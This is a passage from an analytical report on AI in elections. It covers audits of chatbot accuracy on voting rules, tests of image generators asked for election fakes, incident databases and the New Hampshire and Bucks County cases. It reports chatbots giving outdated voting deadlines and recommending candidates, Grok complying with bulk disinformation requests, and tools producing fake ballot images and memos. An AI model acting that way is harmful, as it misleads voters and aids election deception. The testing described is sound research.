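Many of the errors involved rules that had recently changed. Every model, in at least one language, wrongly warned Pennsylvanians that a wrong or missing date on the outer envelope could by itself invalidate a mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. In Arizona, where voters had five calendar days to fix a signature problem, every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. All the models scored low for Arizona, which suggests that current information was hard to find. Scores for Ohio ranged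 from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the models differed in how well they handled complicated rules. The researchers picked states because they had new laws, lawsuits or past controversies, so the models may do better nationally.

The January 2024 workshop tested only English, so it could not have found the gap between languages. In ISD's tests, the pass rate fell to 55% in Spanish, mostly because answers had the right basic information but left out the exception or the deadline that a voter needed. De la Fuente and colleagues don't expect general improvements in the models to close this gap.

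An audit led by Kevin Greene of Princeton University found better results. According to Bode and Groome, it tested chatbots and Google's AI search summaries on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Most of these tools answered accurately about 92 to 95% of the time. Some models gave no answer, and answers were again worse in Spanish than in English.

A nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the largest audit. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that by late October the audit had analysed 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 races. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying NPR's account of the October data, reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained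 errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Forum AI found in May 2026 that four leading chatbots failed on election questions 90% of the time. An answer failed if it fell short on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

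| Test | When | What counted as a failure | Share of answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects | January 2024 | Majority of raters found it misleading or untrue | 51% | Angwin and colleagues |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Any factual error | Nearly 36% | Bloomberg Government |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | A fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% | Bloomberg Government |
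| ISD, English | June 2026 | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| ISD, English | June 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% | Bot Mutiny |
| Princeton | 2026 | Inaccurate | About 5–8% | Bode and Groome |

The 2026 results are more consistent than they appear. If incomplete answers are excluded, ISD's 12% is close to the 13.9% in the much larger audit, and Princeton's figure is slightly lower. Forum AI's figure is the outlier, but its election questions came from a broader test of news and politics, which leaves more room for error than questions about deadlines.

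The models probably improved after 2024, but the fall from 51% to about 12% exaggerates how much. A workshop rater could mark down an answer for a broken link or a wrong phone number late in the text, and longer answers in that test were also less accurate. The questions, places and models had all changed by 2026. OpenAI's model did best both times and improved more modestly, from 81% of answers not judged inaccurate to 89% judged both accurate and complete.

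Some of the improvement may come from web search. Many of the 2024 errors seemed to come from old training data, whereas ISD tested its models with search on. Only about a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and a missing source usually meant that the model had not searched.

Repeated tests with a fixed design provide better evidence, and the nonprofit States United Democracy Center ran one over a shorter period. CyberScoop reports that it asked the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI search basic election questions about six swing states, in two rounds. States United Democracy Center (2026) found that the answers, nearly 1,000 in total, improved between autumn 2025 and winter 2026. Even so, they directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time, two years after OpenAI had promised to send voters to an authoritative source.

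AI companies seem to have become less cautious about advising voters. In 2024, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to "recommend candidates even when asked explicitly" (*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, 2026). By September 2026, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as opening up to questions about the midterms. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, found that chatbots were recommending candidates. When NPR pressed five of them, four listed people to vote for.

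### Questions with a lie inside

A later test found similarly strong results to the January 2024 answers about the stolen-election claim. In 2026, the Brennan Center tested six chatbots on rigged machines, mass voter fraud and other familiar falsehoods, using the biographies and social media feeds of election deniers as a guide. One of the researchers reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) that none of the six endorsed the false claims, even under pressure. Larry Norden, a co-author, said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that the result had really surprised him. He had expected worse because chatbots tend to flatter and agree with their users.

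ISD's loaded questions produced similar results. The models refuted the false or misleading claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish, and affirmed it in only 4 of 300 English answers. An AI model marked the answers, and analysts who checked a 5% sample judged its marking at least 92% accurate.

But answers that rejected a conspiracy theory could still get facts wrong. In the Brennan Center's test, half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. Claude correctly explained why it was implausible that someone could rig an election by bribing a single worker, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the dead links pointed to federal pages that Norden said the Trump administration had taken down.

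Models had more trouble refuting less famous claims. Five of the six models ISD tested failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues think models do well on old fraud claims because journalists have thoroughly debunked those claims, and they warn that the finding may not extend to new or local claims.

Earlier tests support that warning. In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, tested ten chatbots on stories invented by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow who ran fake local news sites. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Check your sources* (2024), the chatbots repeated the false stories 32% of the time and cited the fake sites as reliable sources. The stories were recent, and few fact-checkers had addressed them.

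Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* tested chatbots on five myths about the 2024 election, including one about fraudulent registration forms in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania. Most debunked the myths or gave no answer, but ChatGPT failed to debunk them. Microsoft's Copilot debunked four and declined to address the fifth, even though it ran on OpenAI's technology. The responses evidently depended heavily on what each company had built around the model.

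NewsGuard also regularly tested chatbots on false claims in the news, so its figures can be compared over time. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), false claims appeared in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Chatbots may have improved since. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tried 30 questions built on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. Chatbots handled them well, though AI search summaries did less well. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), one question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot corrected the premise. This test was separate from NewsGuard's regular ones, so it can't show how far the error rate fell.

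Norden is optimistic that chatbots can answer election lies because the lies are repetitive. The details change, but the story is still that somebody stuffed the ballot box or that new ballots turned up after the polls closed. This reasoning works for attacks on the voting process, which most of the tabletop exercises also rehearsed, but less well for a new smear of a named person. In October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

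### Fakes on request

Tests of image generators come closest to what the officials in Arizona and the White House had rehearsed. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published its test of Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. CCDH wrote 40 requests about the coming presidential election and counted how often the tools produced an image that could support a false claim. *Fake Image Factories*, its report on the test, states that they did so 41% of the time.

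Website Planet's *GenAI Produces False Election-Related Images* reports a higher rate, 59%, for images promoting disinformation about voting. The overall rate was much lower, so the tools were presumably harder to use against candidates. A company can block the names of a few famous politicians far more easily than every picture of a ballot box. The White House scenario, in which a candidate destroyed ballots, was therefore harder to fake with these tools than the New York one, in which anonymous people dumped them.

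A rate of 41% is more serious than it sounds, because a propagandist can keep trying and needs only one convincing picture. But CCDH tested only what the tools would make, so its results don't show what people were actually making with them.

Cloned voices were central to the Arizona exercise, and some participants in the January 2024 workshop spent the afternoon simulating voice and video cloning. The organisers did not compare the tools, so that session produced no scores, unlike the text tests.

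The Brennan Center's 2026 tests covered images, video and audio. Ahmed reports that every tool produced convincing false content, including a picture of someone cramming mail ballots into a drop box, a government memo claiming there were millions of ineligible voters, and an invented raid on people registering voters. Norden noted that the text in the images now looked real, whereas a couple of years earlier it might have exposed a fake. The tools sometimes added persuasive, unrequested details, such as government seals.

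Most chatbots refused when the testers asked for help producing such material in bulk, but Grok did not. One of its answers stated that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities. In other cases, a tool made most of the requested picture but left out the incriminating detail. Ahmed considers this a weak barrier because the detail is easy to restore. Given the same request, one version of ChatGPT was far stricter than another.

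The figures of 41% and 100% don't show that the attack success rate rose, because the two tests measured different things. CCDH counted the share of requests that succeeded. The Brennan Center found that requests succeeded at least some of the time on every tool, which could also have been true in 2024. The tests also used different tools and requests.

However, the Brennan Center repeated its image test in October 2026, less than a month before the midterms. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, retested six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI. In the spring, ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in response to requests about election fraud. By October it consistently returned cartoons, and the gap between its two versions had closed. Meta AI, by contrast, had refused in April to make a fake executive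 order on mail voting but produced one in October, though with some garbled text.

The chatbots failed more uniformly at recognising fakes. Norden's team gave them AI-made images and asked whether the images were authentic, reasoning that a suspicious voter would do the same. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. Some answers attributed the images to photographers or tied them to real events.

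A new California law, which took effect in August, requires AI companies to embed a digital label in the images their tools generate, which should make those images easier to spot. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) repeated the test after the law took effect and found that most chatbots didn't check for the labels. Norden also pointed out that the law doesn't require one company's label to be readable by another company's tool. Visible marks, which people can check without a tool, were also becoming less common. Gemini put one on its images in the spring but no longer did by October.

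## What AI misuse was recorded in 2024, and how reliable are the counts?

CCDH could calculate how often image generators gave it misleading election pictures because its staff made all the requests, but no one has a comparable figure for the public. The main evidence of what people did with AI in 2024 is a set of lists that journalists, academics and civil society groups compiled from cases they came across. *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025) compared eight of them. The largest, run by the Abundance Institute, had more than 46,500 entries, but these are news articles about AI and the US election, so a single fake can appear many times. Lists of individual incidents are far shorter.

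WIRED's AI Elections Project set out to log every use of AI in and around the 2024 elections worldwide, almost regardless of purpose. When Kapoor and Narayanan analysed it, it had 78 cases, including candidates' own chatbots, fake celebrity endorsements, speeches that Indonesian consultants wrote with AI, and deepfake pornography of an American congresswoman. It also included the Slovak recording of September 2023, which came too early to test how well the White House or Arizona exercises anticipated misuse.

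*Spitting Images*, a map kept by the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, also begins with Slovakia. It starts on 1 September 2023 and covers AI-made audio, video and images, but not text. An item must show a politician's likeness, come from a candidate or party, or directly concern an election. It must also have drawn attention from international news media or fact-checkers. Several fakes that tell the same story at about the same time count as one. *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports 133 deepfakes in 30 countries, 69% of them with AI-generated audio.

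CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, counted only cases that had gone viral. It confirmed 16 during the UK general election, according to the engineering body IET (2024), and 11 during the EU and French elections combined, according to ECCI's *Cyber security – AI impacted EU elections* (2024), which reposts an article from the news site Euractiv. Its later study of the US campaign, as summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024), described the volume of viral AI disinformation as "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate".

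The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, was much less selective. Its report *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and records 215 incidents. IPIE (2025) says in its press release that it searched media worldwide for every reported political use of generative AI, from deepfakes to voter targeting. Candidates and parties were responsible for a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors for a fifth. The source of 46% was unknown, so it is hard to say whether the red-teaming exercises chose the right attackers.

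*Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a Purdue University database of political deepfakes that goes back to 2017, includes cheap fakes and isn't limited to elections. The team started with images and videos, mostly from the US, and left audio-only items for later, which would exclude the New Hampshire robocall. Researchers at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics instead wanted to find out how campaigns were using AI, especially in local races (*When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, 2025). They asked political consultants for examples but received very few. They then searched Meta's and Google's advertising archives by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created", and ended up with 71 examples.

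| Dataset | Period and place | What qualifies | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED AI Elections Project | 2024 elections, worldwide | Known uses of AI for political content | 78 | Knight First Amendment Institute |
| Spitting Images | From September 2023, worldwide | AI audio, video or images with international coverage or a fact-check | 133 | German Marshall Fund |
| CETaS, UK | June–July 2024 | Confirmed viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 | IET |
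| CETaS, EU and France | June–July 2024 | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 11 | ECCI |
| IPIE review | 2024, 50 countries | Any reported political use of generative AI | 215 | IPIE |
| AI Political Archive | 2024, US | AI in political communications, including advertising | 71 | NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | From 2017, mainly US | Political deepfakes and cheap fakes, images and video | Over 700 | Linzer and colleagues |

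Even the size of a database can be hard to establish. The NYU researchers put Purdue's database at just under 500 examples in an article published the same month as the figure of over 700.

### Deceptive, harmful or neither

Kapoor and Narayanan sorted WIRED's 78 cases by intent, counting a case as deceptive if somebody had used AI to make people believe something outright false. In their case-by-case table, Princeton University's *WIRED data*, they coded the New Hampshire robocall as deceptive, with voting misinformation as its purpose, and estimated that a human Biden impersonator would have cost $200 an hour. They coded a deepfake of Kari Lake, a Republican Senate candidate, as non-deceptive because an Arizona newsletter had made it to teach readers how easily video can be manipulated. Both fakes imitate a real politician, but the coding depends on whether the audience was supposed to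 know they were fake.

The 78 cases split evenly, with 39 deceptive and 39 not. Kapoor and Narayanan had said in an early version of the essay that most of the AI use was not deceptive, but they later corrected this. They added that non-deceptive cases are a majority, 39 of 74, excluding four financial scams in which swindlers used deepfakes of politicians to promote things like a cryptocurrency trading platform. They argue that scams do a different kind of harm and need different remedies. That's reasonable, but not all researchers exclude scams. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, written for CETaS, Stockwell (2025) treats them as one of the main ways people misused AI in the elections of 2025.

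Nine of the non-deceptive cases were still harmful. They were the pornographic deepfake, three cases of hateful material from far-right parties in France, Italy and Germany, four of chatbots giving wrong information, and an AI-written fake news site. Adding them to the deceptive cases brings the total to 48 of 78, or 62%. Someone using the same list could therefore report that 47% of AI use in elections was deceptive (without the scams) or that 62% was deceptive or harmful.

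This partly explains an apparent conflict with IPIE's finding that AI had a harmful role in 69% of incidents. That figure also depends on how the press covered each incident, since IPIE's press release describes these as cases "portrayed as" harmful. Reporters mostly write about AI in elections when something has gone wrong.

Individual codes are debatable too. Kapoor and Narayanan classed fake pictures of Donald Trump with Black voters as deceptive, but not a video that falsely showed Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as India's prime minister. Another coder might well have classed the video as deceptive. Kapoor and Narayanan also found that one of WIRED's "AI-generated" videos had used a hired actor. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) merges two trackers and sorts the uses into seven practices rather than as deceptive or not: informing, campaigning, dissenting,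 disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing.

These distinctions disappear as people repeat the totals. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* describes all 215 of IPIE's incidents as deepfake disinformation, although nearly a third were not portrayed as harmful and a tenth did not involve creating content.

Estimates of how many elections involved AI depend even more on the definition. TechInformed reports that an early CETaS study found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections (17%) since January 2023. The German Marshall Fund found a significant deepfake campaign in 39% of elections since autumn 2023, and IPIE found at least one incident in 80% of its countries. The periods differ somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from what each group counted. A single campaign video with an AI-generated background could put a country in IPIE's 80%,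 but CETaS would not count it.

### What the lists leave out

The UK counts give a rough check on how complete the lists are. The German Marshall Fund recorded four deepfakes related to the UK election, while CETaS found 16 viral cases in two months, so at least 12 of the CETaS cases were missing from the Fund's map. CETaS counted only viral cases, so one would expect its list to be shorter. It most likely found more because it studied one country closely, while the Fund monitored news alerts for dozens. Counts for France also suggest that a closer search finds more cases. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, reviewed 482 news articles and found 14 AI cases there between January and 12 July 2024. That is more than CETaS found in France and the EU together, though DGAP covered a longer period and did not require cases to go viral.

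If British fakes were missing from an English-language list, fakes in smaller languages must have been missed more often. The Fund's map and Purdue's database both rely mainly on English-language media. The US accounts for 36 of the Fund's 133 deepfakes and 24 of WIRED's 78 cases, far more than its share of the year's voters. Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West, started its own tracker in April 2024 because elections in the Global South might otherwise get too little attention (GIJN, 2024). But it deliberately published only a selection of examples, so its tracker can't fill the gap in the totals. A panellist cited in *Generative AI and Disinformation in 2024 Elections* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2024) said that crude deepfakes of leading politicians circulated without labels in Croatia and that fact-checkers did too little about them. Databases built from fact-checks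 are likely to miss fakes that no fact-checker examines.

The counts also miss deepfakes that stay in private messages. Many of those on the Fund's map first spread through WhatsApp groups and were recorded only because somebody shared them outside those groups. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) found that misinformation made up 26% of the viral content it examined in India, 30.5% in Indonesia and 10.5% in Colombia. These figures don't show how much of the misinformation was AI-made, so they can't be used to estimate the number of missing deepfakes, but they suggest that the public record omits a place where a lot of misinformation circulates.

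This gap matters more than any other for judging the exercises. Arizona's election workers practised with cloned voices that asked for passwords or announced a false court order. A real attack of that kind might reach one person, who might hang up or report it only to the police. It would never go viral or appear in an advertising archive. If the lists contain few such calls, that is only weak evidence that few took place. The lists are much better evidence of how many widely seen fake videos of candidates there were.

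Counting only viral posts also changes which culprits turn up. In The Strategist's *AI disinformation*, a CETaS researcher writes that ordinary people, not foreign states, were behind most of the misleading AI posts that went viral during the UK campaign. A Russian-linked network had also been using chatbots to rewrite news stories, but many of its articles still contained the chatbot instructions, and they attracted little engagement. A count of viral posts would miss foreign propaganda like this. The Digital Forensic Research Lab got a different picture by looking specifically for foreign interference in the US election. Linzer and colleagues report that 39 of the 90 incidents in its tracker involved generative AI.

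The German Marshall Fund's filter may also become less useful over time, because thousands of videos pushing one story could count as a single entry under its rules. Before the UK's May 2026 elections, experts and politicians told PoliticsHome that they were now less worried about a single viral deepfake than about synthetic content in bulk. According to the article, one group of channels had produced more than 56,000 videos and drawn almost 1.2 billion views in 2025.

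News coverage distorts the record. Most of the harmful cases in NYU's archive had already been in the news, according to Linzer and colleagues, while the researchers' own searches found mostly bland and honest uses. The lists therefore probably overstate the harmful share of AI use, even as they understate the total amount. Kevin Paeth of the AI Incident Database pointed out that familiar harms become less newsworthy even if the risk is growing, so a fall in recorded incidents from one election to the next might reflect only a drop in coverage.

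Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that WIRED's list might be missing many entries, but took some reassurance from other lists being about the same size. That similarity is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems, because the lists draw on much of the same news coverage and sometimes on each other. The German Marshall Fund, for instance, takes leads from the AI Incident Database.

### Shares instead of counts

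Meta could see far more than any outside group. Its *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) reports that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during major elections that year, including those in the US, India, Indonesia, Mexico and the EU.

The numerator of that fraction includes only AI content on political and social subjects, while the denominator seems to include misinformation on every subject, so AI's share of political misinformation could be higher. Both exclude anything fact-checkers never examined, and a fake that a fact-checker didn't recognise as AI would count only in the denominator. The figure also doesn't measure how many people saw each item. It is still good evidence that AI fakes did not overwhelm Meta's fact-checkers.

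Clegg adds that Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading American politicians in the month before the US vote. None of those requests could lead to an incident through that tool. But it's unclear from the number how many of the people asking meant to deceive anyone, and some presumably wanted a joke.

*Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of X, estimates that AI generated about 12% of the images and about 1% of the texts in posts about the US election. The image share is much larger than Meta's figure, but the two are compatible because some AI images, such as obvious cartoons of a candidate, aren't misinformation. A tenth of the people who shared AI images were responsible for 80% of them.

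Estimates on this scale depend on automated detection, and Linzer and colleagues warn that public image detectors are unreliable and sometimes contradict one another. Text is even harder to identify, so the low figure for text may partly reflect what the detector missed. This possible undercount matters because Goldstein and colleagues had expected text to be the main danger.

### Did AI change any results?

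CETaS found that AI disinformation had not meaningfully affected the results of the UK, French and European elections. People often merge this with its separate conclusion about the US, where, according to the Euractiv article, it found no conclusive evidence of an effect because there was too little data. DIGIT reported the US finding as a lack of evidence of any measurable impact, which is accurate but easy to misread as a finding that AI had no effect.

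The European conclusion is probably right, though it rests largely on the small number of viral cases. A fake can't sway a voter who never sees it, so low exposure is a sensible reason to expect a small effect. But the researchers couldn't see private messages, which weakens the evidence for low exposure.

CETaS commissioned an analysis of how three prominent US deepfakes spread. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, human influencers who already supported the candidate likely to benefit were mainly responsible. The spread of a parody video of Kamala Harris peaked after Elon Musk shared it. Among the ten most influential accounts spreading a fake video of a smirking Secret Service agent, three were news providers and one was a fact-checking organisation, all presumably trying to warn people. CETaS concluded that such fakes more likely hardened existing beliefs than won over undecided voters.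 That's plausible, but data on who shared a post can't show what its viewers thought before or after they saw it.

The same summary cites a survey in which 48% of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. This is poor evidence that deepfakes changed how people voted. People are bad at judging what influenced them, and someone who only became more certain of a candidate they already preferred could honestly have answered yes.

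Incident counts don't measure how much AI misuse affected elections, because they give a clip seen by 50 people the same weight as one seen by 50 million. View counts don't measure a fake's effect on votes either. That would require knowing who saw it, whether they believed it, and how they would have voted otherwise. Walker and colleagues describe the lack of causal evidence linking deepfakes to real outcomes as a key gap in the research. They explain that it is hard to fill because people see many messages and counter-messages over months, which makes the effect of any single fake difficult to isolate.

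Researchers also had less access to platform data by 2024. In 2020, the Digital Forensic Research Lab's tracker included a score based on engagement data from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. By 2024, Meta had closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow posts on its platforms, and other companies had restricted access to their data. Linzer and colleagues report that the lab had to drop the score.

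The people who kept the lists disagreed about what the incidents meant. The Abundance Institute found no evidence that generative AI had harmed the process or outcome of the US election. NYU's team considered the effect unknown. Adrienne Goldstein of the German Marshall Fund said AI-generated content had a clear impact in specific cases outside the US. Michael Zelenko, who worked on Rest of World's tracker, thought no single item had been decisive but that AI had made the information people encountered "louder and noisier and trashier". A list of separate incidents would not show that kind of gradual loss of trust.

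Most wider reviews concluded that the effect was small. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, the Munich Security Conference's analysis, judged AI disinformation both less common and less damaging than expected. *Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that social, cultural and personal factors influence how people vote more than AI-generated content does. This is a good argument against expecting large swings, but a small effect could decide a close race.

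Calabrese and Müller (2025), in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy Around the World*, describe the EU's elections as largely stable, with the shocking exception of Romania, which cancelled its presidential election late in the year. The weaknesses they identify in Romania concern the funding of online campaigning and TikTok's recommendation system, neither of which a list of deepfakes would have revealed.

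The result of the US election limits what anyone can learn from 2024. Linzer and colleagues point out that Trump won quickly, so the country avoided a long, disputed count, one of the situations in which a convincing fake might have done the most damage. The election therefore did little to test the recount scenario in Lux Capital's game or the threats to the boards that certify results, which the Bipartisan Policy Center's players had considered.

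## Which rehearsed threats came true?

Real events provided a fairer test of the scenarios about misleading voters than of those about recounts. Four real cases resemble what people had rehearsed or tested: a robocall in President Biden's voice, a video of someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania, a chatbot's false list of deadlines, and a fake recording of a Slovak politician. These are the closest matches, so they overstate how well the exercises anticipated actual misuse.

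### A call from the president

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a recorded call that sounded like Joe Biden. The voice dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey", asked listeners to "save your vote for the November election" and warned that voting in the primary would only help Donald Trump. In fact, primary voters could vote again in November.

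Steve Kramer, a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, ordered the calls. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone companies, reconstructed how he did it from emails, text messages and an interview with him. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician, who sent back two versions within 76 minutes using ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

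Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a firm that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, and gave it a list of likely Democratic voters. He asked for about 25,000 calls, but the firm placed only 9,581, the last at 7:12 on Sunday evening. The Munich Security Conference's figure of up to 25,000 recipients is closer to the number of calls he ordered than to the number placed.

He wanted the calls to show a New Hampshire number so that people would be more likely to answer, and he found one in federal campaign filings. It belonged to the treasurer of a group urging Democrats to write Biden's name on the ballot. Voice Broadcasting then added a line telling listeners to ring that number if they wanted no more calls, which quickly exposed the operation. The first voter rang the treasurer at about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the calls were due to begin, and ten more calls followed by about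 eight o'clock. The treasurer began correcting the story that evening and reported the calls to the state attorney general's office on Monday morning, a day before the vote.

Kramer had assured the magician that a false caller ID made the call untraceable, but investigators traced it through the telephone companies. An industry group that tracks illegal robocalls identified Lingo Telecom as having put some of the calls onto the network. Lingo named Life Corp. as its customer, and Life Corp. named Voice Broadcasting and Kramer in a subpoena response dated 7 February. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

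The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The offence was the false caller ID, so the FCC could have fined him even if a human impersonator had recorded the message.

State prosecutors had less success. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Eleven of each went to trial. Kramer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and his lawyers added that Biden wasn't a declared candidate there and that the message never gave his name (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The jury acquitted Kramer on every count in June 2025.

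Kramer also lost a civil case that he had ignored since 2024, brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from repeating the conduct nationwide. He told a reporter he would not pay, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He has also refused to pay the FCC's fine.

Kramer testified that he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. In a radio interview quoted by the FCC, he compared himself to someone who gets through airport security on behalf of a security agency to expose flaws. By that account, the robocall was itself red teaming, carried out on real voters without permission. His behaviour makes this account hard to believe. The magician said Kramer had asked for their emails to be deleted, and Kramer kept quiet for five weeks, until the magician had spoken. Kramer had also worked for Dean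 Phillips, who was running against Biden, though he said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls.

The exercises best anticipated the medium of Kramer's robocall. Arizona's election workers had practised with cloned voices on the telephone five weeks before it, even though neither the Chicago nor the Slovak case had involved phone calls. Arizona's fake callers, however, mostly imitated the secretary of state's staff and tried to fool election workers, whereas Kramer imitated the president and tried to fool voters. The New York simulation was closer, with deepfake calls telling older voters that their polling places had closed, but it may have taken place after the robocall, so it counts for less as a prediction.

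Planners gave less thought to people like Kramer, an American who made his living from elections. The published accounts of Arizona's voicemails name no attacker, and the White House drill assumed the attacker was China. Kramer's experience probably mattered more than the software. He knew how to get a list of voters, whom to pay to call them, and where to find a plausible number. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a voice impersonator could have made the recording about as easily. They estimate that any of the deceptive fakes they studied could be recreated without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, close to the $150 Kramer paid.

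In the Arizona organisers' guide, Harris and colleagues expected people to debunk fakes of famous politicians quickly, so they concentrated on little-known officials and plausible lies about voting procedures. Kramer's call combined a famous politician's voice with a lie about voting. People exposed it quickly, as Harris and colleagues would have predicted, though the callback number helped.

Nobody knows how many voters the fake Biden call kept at home. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) records that the three voters who sued all realised the call was not from Biden, and all voted. This is thin evidence, because people who sue over a fake call are likely to have recognised it as fake. Another recipient told the treasurer that evening that she had received a call from President Biden, so some people may have believed it.

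Campaigns often send recorded messages, so people who received the fake Biden robocall only had to believe that he had recorded one asking them not to vote. Kapoor and Narayanan slightly overstate what the deception required when they say that people had to believe the president was phoning them personally. Biden won the primary on write-in votes, so his support did not collapse, but the call could still have lost him a few hundred votes.

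### Torn ballots in Bucks County

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election, a video spread on X that seemed to show an election worker opening mail ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The worker cursed Trump and tore up ballots marked for him, but put ballots marked for Kamala Harris back in their envelopes. The White House drill ten months earlier had featured a fictional video of a Senate candidate destroying ballots.

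Local officials responded to the video within three hours, according to WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* (2024). Members of the public had reported it, and the county's election board, two Democrats and one Republican, declared it a fake. The dark green on the outer envelopes was the wrong shade, the paper was glossy instead of matte, and no voter had written a return address. Pennsylvania officials are also not allowed to start processing mail ballots until 7 a.m. on Election Day. Anyone who knew how the county handled ballots could make these checks, and the same checks would have exposed an AI video with the same mistakes.

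The next day, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that "Russian actors manufactured and amplified" the video (ODNI, 2024). The agencies based this on intelligence and on the earlier activities of Russian influence groups, and did not mention AI.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies online influence operations, identified the group as Storm-1516, a Russian network that his team had tracked since August 2023. His main evidence was that the X account which popularised the video had also spread several of the network's earlier stories, including the first one his team found.

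The video was almost certainly staged without AI. Two forensics experts examined it for *Video doesn’t show election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county* (Tuquero, 2024). Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, saw no signs of AI and suspected that somebody had staged it. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo knew of no publicly available model that could produce such believable hand movements. That was a good argument in October 2024, though better video generators have since weakened it as a general rule. Linvill added that the person in the video seemed to have a West African accent and that Storm-1516 routinely hires actors from the immigrant community in St Petersburg.

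This network normally staged its videos. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), a review of research on such operations, summarises Microsoft's threat analysts' account of its method. A supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist appears in a video on a channel created for the purpose, and a set of apparently unconnected websites then reports the story. One such video accused Harris of paralysing somebody with her car in 2011. The analysts expected Russian groups to keep using "staged videos, and even AI-enhanced propaganda" before the vote. They came closer than the White House planners to predicting the medium, though they were writing months later and watching a particular group.

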